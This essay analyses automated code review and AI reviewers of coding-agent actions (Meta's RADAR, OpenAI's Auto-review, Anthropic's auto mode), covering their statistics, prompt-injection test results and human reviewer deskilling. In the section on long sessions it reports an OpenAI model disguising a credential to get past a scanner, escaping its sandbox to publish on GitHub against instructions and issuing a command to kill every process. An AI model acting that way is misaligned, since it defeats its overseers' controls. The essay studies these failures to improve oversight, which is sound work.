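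A model with good precision and recall can still leave a lot of risk in the changes it clears. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a similar model at Amazon's Prime Video, where about 5% of changes cause incidents. It reports a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 78.8% on past data from 2024. If 5% of the changes in the test data caused incidents, then out of 1,000 changes the model would flag about 43, of which 39 would be real problems, and miss another 11. About 1.1% of the changes it cleared would then cause incidents, over six times the rate for *all* changes in Meta's test data. The two companies may count incidents differently, but a lab deciding whether to skip human review needs to know the incident rate among cleared changes as well as precision and recall.

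### The results and the selection effect

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that the changes RADAR merged had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes.

RADAR chose the safer changes and left the others to people. Because of this selection effect, these figures do not show that RADAR reviews code better than people do. In the 2023 test data, people had reviewed all the changes, but the safest half caused only 11.5% of the incidents, an incident rate almost eight times lower than the riskier half's. RADAR selects further by excluding sensitive code, requiring good records and rejecting anything with a risk signal. Some of the remaining changes, such as edits to comments, could not cause an incident whoever reviewed them.

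RADAR could have a lower incident rate than human reviewers and still be the worse reviewer, because people review riskier changes. Suppose RADAR lets through 2 incidents per 10,000 low-risk changes, and people reviewing the same changes would let through 1. If people let through 20 per 10,000 on the riskier changes they review, RADAR's incident rate is one tenth of theirs.

The difference between the two results also suggests a selection effect. RADAR's advantage is very large for incidents, which the risk score predicts, and much smaller for reverts, which the score was not built to predict. But a reviewer that was especially good at catching serious flaws could produce the same pattern. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random.

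Even so, the results are good evidence that Meta loses little by leaving these changes to a machine. If other changes still cause incidents at the 2023 rate of 0.17%, RADAR's rate is about 1 in 30,000. That would mean roughly 11 incidents if the rate refers to the changes RADAR merged, or 18 if it refers to all those it reviewed. A perfect human reviewer could have prevented at most these incidents, and reading the merged changes at ten minutes each would have taken about 55,000 hours.

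Engineers could prevent more incidents by spending those hours on risky changes. If a risky change takes half an hour to read, in 55,000 hours they could give a second reading to about 110,000 flagged changes. At the 1.2% rate from the earlier example, around 1,300 of these would cause incidents, and engineers would need to catch only about 1 in 70 of them to prevent 18 incidents. This is the best argument for allocating by risk, but it depends on engineers spending the saved time on risky changes.

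It also counts only harm recorded as an incident, so it leaves out security holes that nobody has found yet and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Adams and colleagues point out that engineers may also fix a fault before it becomes an incident.

A footnote in their paper partially answers the selection problem. Its wording is slightly garbled, but it seems to mean that domain experts examined every incident and concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. The experts were right to consider what a person would have done with the same change. Hindsight usually makes a flaw look more obvious than it was, so one might have expected them to overestimate what a reviewer would catch. But the paper doesn't explain how they reached their judgment, how many incidents they examined, or whether they knew that RADAR had approved the changes. Their finding also doesn't cover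 the reverts, some of which a reviewer might well have prevented.

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%", which cannot be literally true because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reads the figure as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. It could also mean that human-reviewed changes take 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction about 77%. The time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. Selection also affects these comparisons, because simple changes would close faster with human reviewers too.

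### What a random trial could add

Meta has also run an experiment on high-risk changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues took 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% and randomly gave about half of them an extra expert reviewer. Authors who tried to merge without resolving the warning saw a message requesting a reason. In the group with the extra reviewer, authors abandoned 13% more of their changes, reviewers wrote 6% more comments, and the number of changes whose final version was no longer high-risk was 9.6% higher. The whole process took only 0.45% longer.

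Because Meta assigned the reviewers at random, selection can't explain these differences. However, the trial did not measure whether incidents fell. A lower risk score is weaker evidence, because code authors could avoid the extra reviewer by getting their score below the threshold, and they may sometimes have made a change look safer without making it safer. Even if the trial had measured incidents, each group would have had about 70 at the rates in the 2023 data, so only a drop of roughly a third would have stood out from chance.

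Meta could run a similar trial on RADAR by sending a random tenth of the changes it approves to human reviewers, without telling them that RADAR has approved them. At 15,000 approvals a day, a month-long trial would cover about 45,000 changes and one or two incidents, which are too few to draw conclusions from. But the reviewers could record every serious flaw they found before the changes were merged. If they found almost none, Meta would have direct evidence that human review adds little to these changes. It would also have training data showing which changes are safe without a human reviewer.

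Such a trial would be particularly useful when Meta moves a threshold. Meta once relaxed the required risk score from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this let RADAR approve more changes without reducing safety, but they give rates only for all 535,290 changes together, not for those before and after the move. A combined rate can hide a higher incident rate among the newly admitted changes. If the safest quarter caused 1 incident per 100,000 changes and the next quarter caused 9, the combined rate would be 5, which is still a thirty-fourth of the 2023 average, even though the newly admitted changes would be nine times as risky as those RADAR approved before. The decision to relax a threshold should therefore depend on the incident rate among the changes that would be newly admitted.

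### GreenLight

PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building AI models, has adopted the same approach. PyTorch began at Meta but now belongs to an independent foundation and has contributors from many organisations. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reported in November that GreenLight, an AI reviewer and open-source version of RADAR, can now approve changes that PyTorch's maintainers submit.

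The plan dates from May, when PyTorch (2026) set out its rules for AI coding. The team wanted to speed up changes that were already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging. The method relies on trust in the author, so they planned to limit it to maintainers who could already approve changes to the affected files. An outside contributor's change would still need a human reviewer, however safe it looked.

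This limit matters because RADAR excludes open-source code. Under PyTorch's rules, people are also expected to read every line of AI-written code that they submit to the main codebase, so a change that GreenLight approves should have had at least one human reader, its author, while a RACER change may have had none. The arrangement depends on maintainers following the rule and on nobody taking over a maintainer's account. An attacker who took over an account would only have to get a harmful change past the model and the other automatic checks, without a second person reviewing it.

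The same document describes a planned AI tool that would check changes against fixed lists, for example to catch mistakes about which part of a program owns a piece of memory. It argues that AIs never get bored, while a human reviewer may forget to look, which resembles the machine half of the Fitts list. PyTorch intends the tool to assist human reviewers, not replace them. The project therefore uses comparison allocation for particular kinds of flaw and allocation by risk for whole changes.

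Other companies now let a model approve code too. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) reports that the average time to merge in that codebase, which belongs to the web company Vercel, fell from 29 hours to 10.9. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that customers of its coding assistant can let it approve changes, though this is off by default. However, Houck reports that many developers want AI to flag risky changes but not to merge code or take final responsibility, and quotes one who didn't want it "to just act as a red-light / green-light".

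Teams that allow automatic approval have to choose how to sort their changes. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* sorts them by location. A policy file can set how many people must approve changes to each part of the codebase and where Claude may approve, and the strictest applicable rule is used. Meta once used a similar method for its code freezes, with experts listing the risky parts of the codebase. It switched to a risk score because the lists needed constant updating and treated an edited comment in a risky file like any other change to that file. An advantage of a list over a score is that engineers can read it and know before they start whether another person will review their work.

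## OpenAI's replacement of user approvals for agent actions

Until April 2026, when OpenAI's coding agent Codex needed permission for a command, it stopped working until the user answered. OpenAI then released Auto-review, in which a second model answers these requests. By October, OpenAI required Auto-review for Codex use inside the company, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026).

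### Constant prompts or full access

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the internet. In the default mode, it had to ask the user before doing anything outside these limits. Many of the requests were mundane, such as fetching a web page or running a short Python script. Users could instead choose Full Access mode, which removed both the sandbox and the approval requests.

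Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe three ways in which the prompts failed to protect people:

- Users approved commands without fully understanding them, because they lacked the expertise or had grown tired of reviewing. The second cause is called approval fatigue.
- Users wrote permanent exceptions that were far too broad. A sizable minority inside OpenAI had exempted every command beginning with the word "python", and a Python program can do almost anything its user can. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no restrictions.
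- Users switched to Full Access, where the agent's own training was the only thing restraining it.

Trębacz and colleagues don't say how common each failure was, but Anthropic has published figures for a rival product, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands. Many of these permissions covered any Python or JavaScript program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off altogether. A user can easily judge one prompt, but not hundreds a day during other work, so this division of work fails the second of Feigh and Pritchett's requirements.

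### How the second model decides

OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox keeps the same limits, and the only change is who answers the approval requests.

Suppose a user asks Codex to update a project's documentation, and Codex tries to download a template from an unfamiliar website. The sandbox blocks the download, so Codex requests an exception. The reviewer, a separate Codex agent, receives the exact request and a shortened record of the session, which includes the user's messages and the relevant commands and their results, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look at files for more context, though it rarely does. It then weighs what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the download.

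If the reviewer refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex must find a materially safer way to continue or ask the user. Codex may not pursue the same result through a workaround. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, it stops working on the request. A user can approve one refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and may refuse it despite the user's approval if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

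Trębacz and colleagues separated the reviewer from the working agent because the working agent is trained to finish tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

Both models operate within fixed rules. OpenAI's own settings keep Codex inside the sandbox, list websites that it may or may not contact, and exempt specific harmless commands from review (OpenAI, 2026). When security software reports something odd, another AI agent reads the logs and passes its analysis to the security team.

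### Ten thousand actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with a snapshot of Codex at work inside OpenAI:

| What happened to the action | Number | What or who settled it |
|---|---|---|
| It stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 | Fixed limits |
| It needed an exception and got one | 713 | The reviewing model |
| The reviewer refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 | The reviewing model |
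| The reviewer refused, and Codex stopped to ask | 3 | The user |

In the old default mode, all 720 requests for an exception would have interrupted somebody, but with Auto-review only three did. The table shows that little of the protection comes from judgment of any kind, since fixed limits settle 93% of the actions and do so the same way every time. These proportions depend on the sandbox's settings and the kind of work.

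The documentation advises users who get too many reviews to adjust these limits before making the reviewer more lenient. It also warns against broad exceptions, which let commands skip the reviewer just as they used to skip the user. Replacing the user therefore doesn't fix the second of the three failures. Claude Code's equivalent, auto mode, ignores the broadest exceptions while it is on.

### Why a high approval rate says little about safety

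OpenAI tested the reviewer on real requests and on invented dangerous ones:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests from OpenAI staff's sessions, March 2026 | Approved 99.1% |
| Invented over-eager actions, where the agent exceeds what the user wanted | Refused 90.3% |
| Invented cases of planted instructions, where text in a file or web page tries to redirect the agent | Refused 99.3% |

Trębacz and colleagues present the first result as a measure of convenience, and it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of safety. Suppose that 10 of the 720 requests in the snapshot were dangerous. Here is how three imaginary reviewers would do:

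| Reviewer | Requests approved | Dangerous requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 10 |
| Refuses seven requests at random | 99.0% | About 10 |
| Catches 90.3% of the dangerous ones, with no false alarms | 98.7% | About 1 |

The useless reviewers have the higher approval rates because dangerous actions are so rare. Only recall distinguishes the third reviewer from the others, and even that reviewer lets through about one dangerous action for every 10,000 actions the agent takes.

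The snapshot contains seven refusals. If ten requests had been dangerous, a reviewer with 90.3% recall would have refused about nine of them. Either fewer than ten were dangerous, or the reviewer missed a larger share than it did in the tests, and the snapshot doesn't show which.

Another problem with the 99.1% is that OpenAI calculated it on requests that users had approved, and Trębacz and colleagues consider such approvals unreliable. A reviewer would have scored worse for rightly refusing a request that a tired user had approved with little scrutiny.

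Refusal rates are also a poor basis for comparing products. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a reviewer at the coding-tool company Cursor that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, four times OpenAI's share. Cursor's reviewer may be stricter, or Cursor's users may ask for riskier things.

The recall figures are more informative but depend on what OpenAI counted. Recall is 99.3% for attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data elsewhere, but drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer let the additional cases through mostly because it didn't consider them serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. That may be right, but a test is less useful when its designers excuse the failures afterwards. They also warn that testers misled the reviewer into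 approving commands, and that the reviewer does not guarantee security.

Invented cases are hard to avoid in testing because real disasters are too rare, but they may be easier to recognise than real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of the auto mode reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 over-eager actions from employees' real sessions. The two sets contain different kinds of danger, and with only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for over-eager actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The real cases also include only actions that somebody refused or later flagged, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. OpenAI also can't yet confidently measure how much a separate system that monitors its coding agents misses in real traffic, according to IT Brief UK.

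An outside test of planted instructions was less favourable to OpenAI. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to hijack OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 19% succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.8% with Auto-review. Auto-review therefore reduced the success rate by about 70%, much less than one would expect from a reviewer that refuses 99.3% of such actions. Some attacks may never have reached the reviewer, which checks only actions that need approval. No attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review since the test.

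### Whether users did any better

Trębacz and colleagues do not report human recall on the same cases. Comparison allocation requires that number, so OpenAI replaced the user without publishing evidence that the model checks actions better. Their case depends on the claim that human approval had become nominal. If users approve everything, a model with 90% recall, or even 50%, is a large improvement.

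The best evidence for this claim came from Anthropic three months later. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode's reviewer blocked the same commands 937 times (89%).

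The testers would have added almost nothing as a second check. They caught six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the model let through, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both the model and the tester would have raised recall from 89.0% to 89.6%. Even if the testers' misses had been independent of the model's, the testers would have caught only about 16 of the 116, because they caught so few dangerous commands overall.

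Approval fatigue only partly explains why testers let dangerous commands through. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Fatigue may account for the decline, but they missed about five in six even early on. Showing users fewer prompts would probably not have made them good reviewers.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a deleted folder, which could have made them careless. Weaker evidence from ordinary use supports the result. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. As with RADAR at Meta, nobody assigned the sessions at random, and users who choose auto mode may give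 their agents different work.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Like the 99.1% figure, this is weak evidence of careless review, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of prompts if one in a hundred were dangerous. The same users' 39% rejection rate for the plans Claude proposes before starting a task is more informative. They may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because it's dangerous, but they are evidently reading it.

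Auto-review therefore probably stops more dangerous actions than the users it replaced, though nobody has published a test of both on the same cases. This conclusion applies to typical users answering routine prompts. None of these experiments tested an engineer who knows a production database well and slowly reads a single command to it. Anthropic said its early version was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it still recommends that people check changes to such infrastructure themselves.

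### Permission that only the user can give

A user can authorise an agent to delete their files by approving the deletion, while a model can only infer whether the user would have agreed. Recall scores don't capture this advantage of asking users. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, its reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, it treated a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

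Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested how much this matters. They gave Codex, Claude Code and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks whose limits were deliberately unclear. In one, the user asks the agent to remove old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't state this limit. Codex's reviewer approved 78 of the 84 actions that went beyond the answer key (93%). It refused 12 of the 116 permitted actions (10%), slightly more than the 7% of forbidden actions it refused.

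That is far worse than OpenAI's 90.3%, but the test was close to impossible because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A stronger OpenAI model did no better on the same actions, approving 82 of the 84, although Trębacz and colleagues had found that more powerful models judged both risk and intent better.

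Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose files and which parts of the system the agent could touch. Codex's reviewer now let through 20% to 26% of the same 84 actions. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with these limits, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs.

This suggests a better division of labour than the old prompts or a model that guesses. The user, who knows what is off limits, says so once at the start, and the model checks each action against those limits. This would also use people where they seem to pay attention, since stating limits is more like reviewing a plan than answering repeated prompts. But the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Real users will forget things, and Yang and colleagues didn't test what happens then.

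Codex's reviewer can approve actions that break a limit the user has stated. In one run, it rated 30 of the forbidden actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them. Its explanations nearly always mentioned that the effect was small or reversible. Weighing permission against risk reduces interruptions, but a user who has written "only my files" presumably wants that limit to hold even when the damage would be minor. A lab would do better to enforce such limits with a fixed rule in the sandbox.

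### When every step looks acceptable

Auto-review reviews one action at a time, and only when the action needs an exception to the sandbox's limits. For example, an agent asked to speed up a project's tests might skip a slow test of the login page, move the login code to another file, and later delete the skipped test because nothing seems to use it. These edits would leave the login untested, but the reviewer would never see a request because each edit is defensible and stays inside the sandbox.

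OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes incidents involving an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one, while solving a problem, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions, which it tried to recover. A scanner detected a credential and blocked its first attempt, so the model disguised the credential and continued. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome. In another incident, staff had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants in the public contest had already copied the method.

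OpenAI doesn't say whether Auto-review was checking these sessions. In principle, a long session gives a step-by-step reviewer more chances to notice something. If a session contains *k* dangerous actions and the reviewer catches each one independently with recall *r*, then:

P(at least one refusal) = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*

With four dangerous actions and a recall of 60%, the reviewer refuses at least one of them 97% of the time. Trębacz and colleagues report a similar result, finding that the reviewer would have refused at least one action in 96.1% of a set of difficult recorded sessions. But the calculation requires each dangerous action to look dangerous by itself. If none does, recall is close to zero and more steps don't help. An action that runs before the first refusal may also have already done its damage.

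OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that checks the whole session, as it develops, for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who examines the session and decides whether it should continue. This brings a person back into the process, but the user now makes an occasional large decision rather than answering hundreds of small questions. Making that decision may require working out what an agent has been doing for several hours.

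To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on the machine it was using. The command did no harm because it timed out before it ran, so the low rating seems to reflect what happened rather than what the model tried to do.

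## What happens to the people who still review

In each system described so far, people still do some of the work. Engineers at Meta read the riskier code changes, and an OpenAI user decides what to do when a monitor pauses a long session. The safety of these arrangements depends partly on how well people do this remaining work, which has changed from what it was before, as the critics of substitution predicted.

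### Reviewers at Microsoft

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked developers at a large software company how reviewing has changed since AI began helping to write the code. They don't name the company, but it is evidently Microsoft, since three of the four researchers work there and the other did the study as an intern. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom they chose for their heavy reviewing load, and then surveyed a random sample of reviewers in July and August 2026. The survey drew 2,590 responses, though only about 240 to 320 people answered each question about change over time:

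| Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding | Agree, or more often | Disagree, or less often |
|---|---|---|
| My reviews have moved towards higher-level concerns, such as design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| I spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem | 56% | 15% |
| Reviewing drains me more | 56% | 24% |
| Reviews feel less like a chance to mentor the author | 62% | 19% |
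| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain the change | 49% | 26% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |

The shift in the first row could be an improvement. If a model finds the small mistakes, an engineer can concentrate on whether the change is a good idea, which roughly matches the Fitts list. Some interviewees described it that way, but others had moved to higher-level concerns because they no longer had time to read the code. One said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

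Reviewers used to read a reliable colleague's changes more lightly, but now they can't tell how much of a change the colleague wrote or even read. One interviewee concluded that every change needs the scrutiny he would give an intern's. Flaws can also be harder to see. In one case, an AI-written fix solved its problem but would have broken the way people view their mail nearly all the time, and the team only noticed after merging it.

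These are reviewers' impressions, and nobody counted the flaws they missed. Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those frustrated by AI-written code may have been more likely to answer. Survey respondents were less negative than interviewees in some respects. For example, 31% said that authors now ignore their comments less often, while 24% said it happens more often. The interviewees had heavier reviewing loads, so the damage may depend on how much code a person has to read.

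### Why AI help did not show up as relief

Most respondents (82%) had used AI to review code. Among those asked about its effects, 78% said it had made their reviews better and 4% said worse, while 68% said it had made them faster and 11% said slower. But Newman and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI more had less trouble keeping up with the volume of reviews, and those who had used it at all reported slightly more trouble than those who had not.

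AI may be helping reviewers even if those who use it spend more time reviewing than those who don't, because the people with the longest queues have the most reason to use it. Suppose some engineers have 6 hours of reviewing a week and others have 15, and only the second group adopts AI. If it cuts their reviewing time by a third, they still spend 10 hours a week, so they look worse off than the non-users even though AI saved them 5 hours each. One interviewee had built his own reviewing agent because he faced the prospect of reviewing code for eight hours a day.

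The correlation would look the same if AI made things worse. It could do so by adding comments for reviewers to read, and 28% of respondents said these were difficult or slow to verify at least half the time. The company could test this by giving a reviewing agent to a random half of its teams and comparing the two groups' review queues after a few months.

The favourable answers about quality are also weak evidence, since reviewers don't know about flaws that both they and the model missed. Many seem to suspect that they miss some. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. Of the four problems with AI review that Newman and colleagues list as most severe, overreliance was the only one for which developers offered no helpful strategy.

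### Bainbridge's ironies

This problem arose in factories and cockpits decades earlier. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable will automate as much as possible, but still leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Her paper explains how this leftover allocation affects the operator.

People are usually left with two jobs, watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new level of output smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only watched may have become a novice again. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

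Knowledge fades in much the same way, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never gain the same knowledge. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because operators so rarely have to step in.

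Watching the machine is no easier. A company installs it because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. The operator can't follow every step and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

The same thing could happen with the page that lets users download their old conversations. Suppose a model catches the missing permission check on 19 out of 20 such pages. On the twentieth, the check exists but fails for an obscure reason, and the model reports that the page is fine. The engineer reading this report hasn't traced a permission check by hand for a year, because the model handled the 19 easier cases that would have kept the engineer in practice for this one.

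Chapanis, Fitts and colleagues, the group behind the Fitts list, foresaw much of this in 1951. They warned against assuming that people can monitor a complex machine and take over when it breaks down. People with little to do become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. An air traffic controller who takes over in an emergency also needs to know what the traffic was doing just beforehand. The group expected pilots who relied too much on the autopilot to lose some of their skill at flying by hand.

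The group had even found new equipment that interfered with training. Most control centres had new boards for tracking flights, arranged so that the assistant couldn't see what the controller was doing. Assistants therefore learned little on the job, and the group thought the authorities might soon have to open special schools. The reviewers who told Newman and colleagues that they do less mentoring may be describing a similar loss of on-the-job training.

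The 1951 group proposed reversing the roles, so that machines monitor people and stop them from making dangerous mistakes. On railways, people already moved the trains while mostly automatic equipment prevented collisions. An automatic security review that can block an engineer's merge follows this advice, but an engineer who approves a model's code after reading another model's report is again the monitor. The group was less certain than its warnings suggest. It called the case against human monitors well supported in one place and a hypothesis in need of testing in another, and acknowledged that people did monitor electrical substations.

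Code review is easier than running a plant in that a code change can usually wait. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. But 42% of Microsoft's reviewers feel pressure to speed up their reviews more often than they used to, and only 13% feel it less often, so the company is losing some of this advantage.

### Deferring to the model

Automation bias may be the most familiar of these problems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) links it to anchoring, here meaning that people agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. The paper also cites research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

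Mitchell and her co-authors summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". They suggest that the damage could reinforce itself, because companies train models on human feedback. If a tired user approves a bad action and that approval becomes training data, the next model learns that the action was acceptable. Their position paper draws on other people's research and includes no experiment, so this loop is a plausible risk that nobody has yet shown to occur.

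The experiments on human-AI pairs described earlier are only indirect evidence of automation bias, which is the failure to correct an AI's wrong answers. A pair can do worse than the AI alone only if the person makes the opposite mistake and overrules some of its right answers. To measure automation bias, a lab could give engineers the same planted flaws with and without a model's report listing no flaws. If they caught 60% of the flaws unaided and 25% after reading the report, the report would have lowered recall by 35 percentage points.

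Evidence from real reviews is mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes merged into these projects had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, similar to the share for changes written by people. But the paper also cites a study in which individual reviewers approved more agent-written changes over time and commented less. Both findings could be true if more changes now get a reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely.

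The GitHub figures also depend on who counts as an independent reviewer. 40.1% of the agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work on them. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if these developers count as independent reviewers, and less if they don't.

### Looking for rare flaws

Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 by the psychologist Norman Mackworth as evidence that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Reviewing code differs somewhat, because there is always something to read and the reviewer sets the pace. But serious problems are rare in both tasks, and a good automatic reviewer leaves even fewer for the human reviewer to find.

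If 1 code change in 500 has a serious flaw, an engineer who reads 40 changes a day will encounter one about every two and a half weeks. If a model catches 80% of the flaws first, that drops to about one every three months. Close reading in between turns up no serious flaws, so it can seem like a waste of time. Approval fatigue among users of coding agents, described in the previous section, is a faster version of this decline in attention.

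Overseeing a model can be dull even in small amounts. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students (*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, 2026). Each tutor had to give feedback on only five conversations a week, but they disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. A new interface let them filter the conversations and share interesting ones with each other. This made the work more stimulating and more sociable, but the tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered. Their doubt was reasonable, because the lecturer used the feedback to update the assistant only once.

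Eight tutors are too few to support general conclusions, and the study didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they missed. It does suggest something a lab could easily try, which is telling reviewers what happened as a result of their comments.

### Losing the skill

The best measurements of lost skill come from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

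The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 examinations afterwards. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Other explanations are harder to exclude. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The two groups of patients may also have differed, because nobody assigned them at random. If doctors tended to turn the AI on for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the examinations without it would have found fewer, even if the doctors' skill hadn't changed. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal differences as a possible explanation and treats the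 result as an early signal. Its search found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way.

A Norwegian trial has since failed to find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 examinations. They counted how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

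| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After losing it, neither group did significantly better or worse than before they had it. For the experienced doctors, who are the fairer comparison with the Polish study, the result does not rule out a fall of about 5 percentage points. The trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which a less attentive doctor might miss first.

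The effect may differ for beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, though, so individual talent could explain the difference.

Together, these studies suggest that skill loss is a real possibility, but its size is very uncertain. They may also understate the risk for code reviewers. A doctor who uses the software still has to examine the whole bowel, and so keeps practising. An engineer who has moved on to design and intent may stop reading code closely, like the operator in Bainbridge's control room. The Microsoft survey can't settle this because it asked about habits and feelings and didn't test ability. Only 8% of its respondents had never reviewed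 code without AI around, so it is also weak evidence on whether newcomers learn to read code closely.

A lab could measure the loss by testing how well its engineers find planted flaws without AI, before it installs an automatic reviewer and again a year later. To avoid the problems of the Polish study, it would also need to test a similar group of engineers who kept working without the reviewer.

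### What might keep reviewers good

Newman and colleagues asked developers which changes to the review process had helped most. The most popular was expecting authors to check their own code, by hand or with AI, before asking a colleague to review it. Of the respondents, 41% had used this or seen it used, and 27% put it in their top two. It probably saves reviewers a lot of needless work, but it also removes the easy flaws, so the ones that reach reviewers are rarer and harder to find. This may worsen the problem of rare flaws, so a lab that adopts this change needs some other way to keep its reviewers in practice.

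**Planted flaws.** A lab can put flawed changes into the queue, tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed, and remove the flaws before anything merges. The studies that Berger and colleagues reviewed provide encouraging but indirect evidence that such feedback helps.

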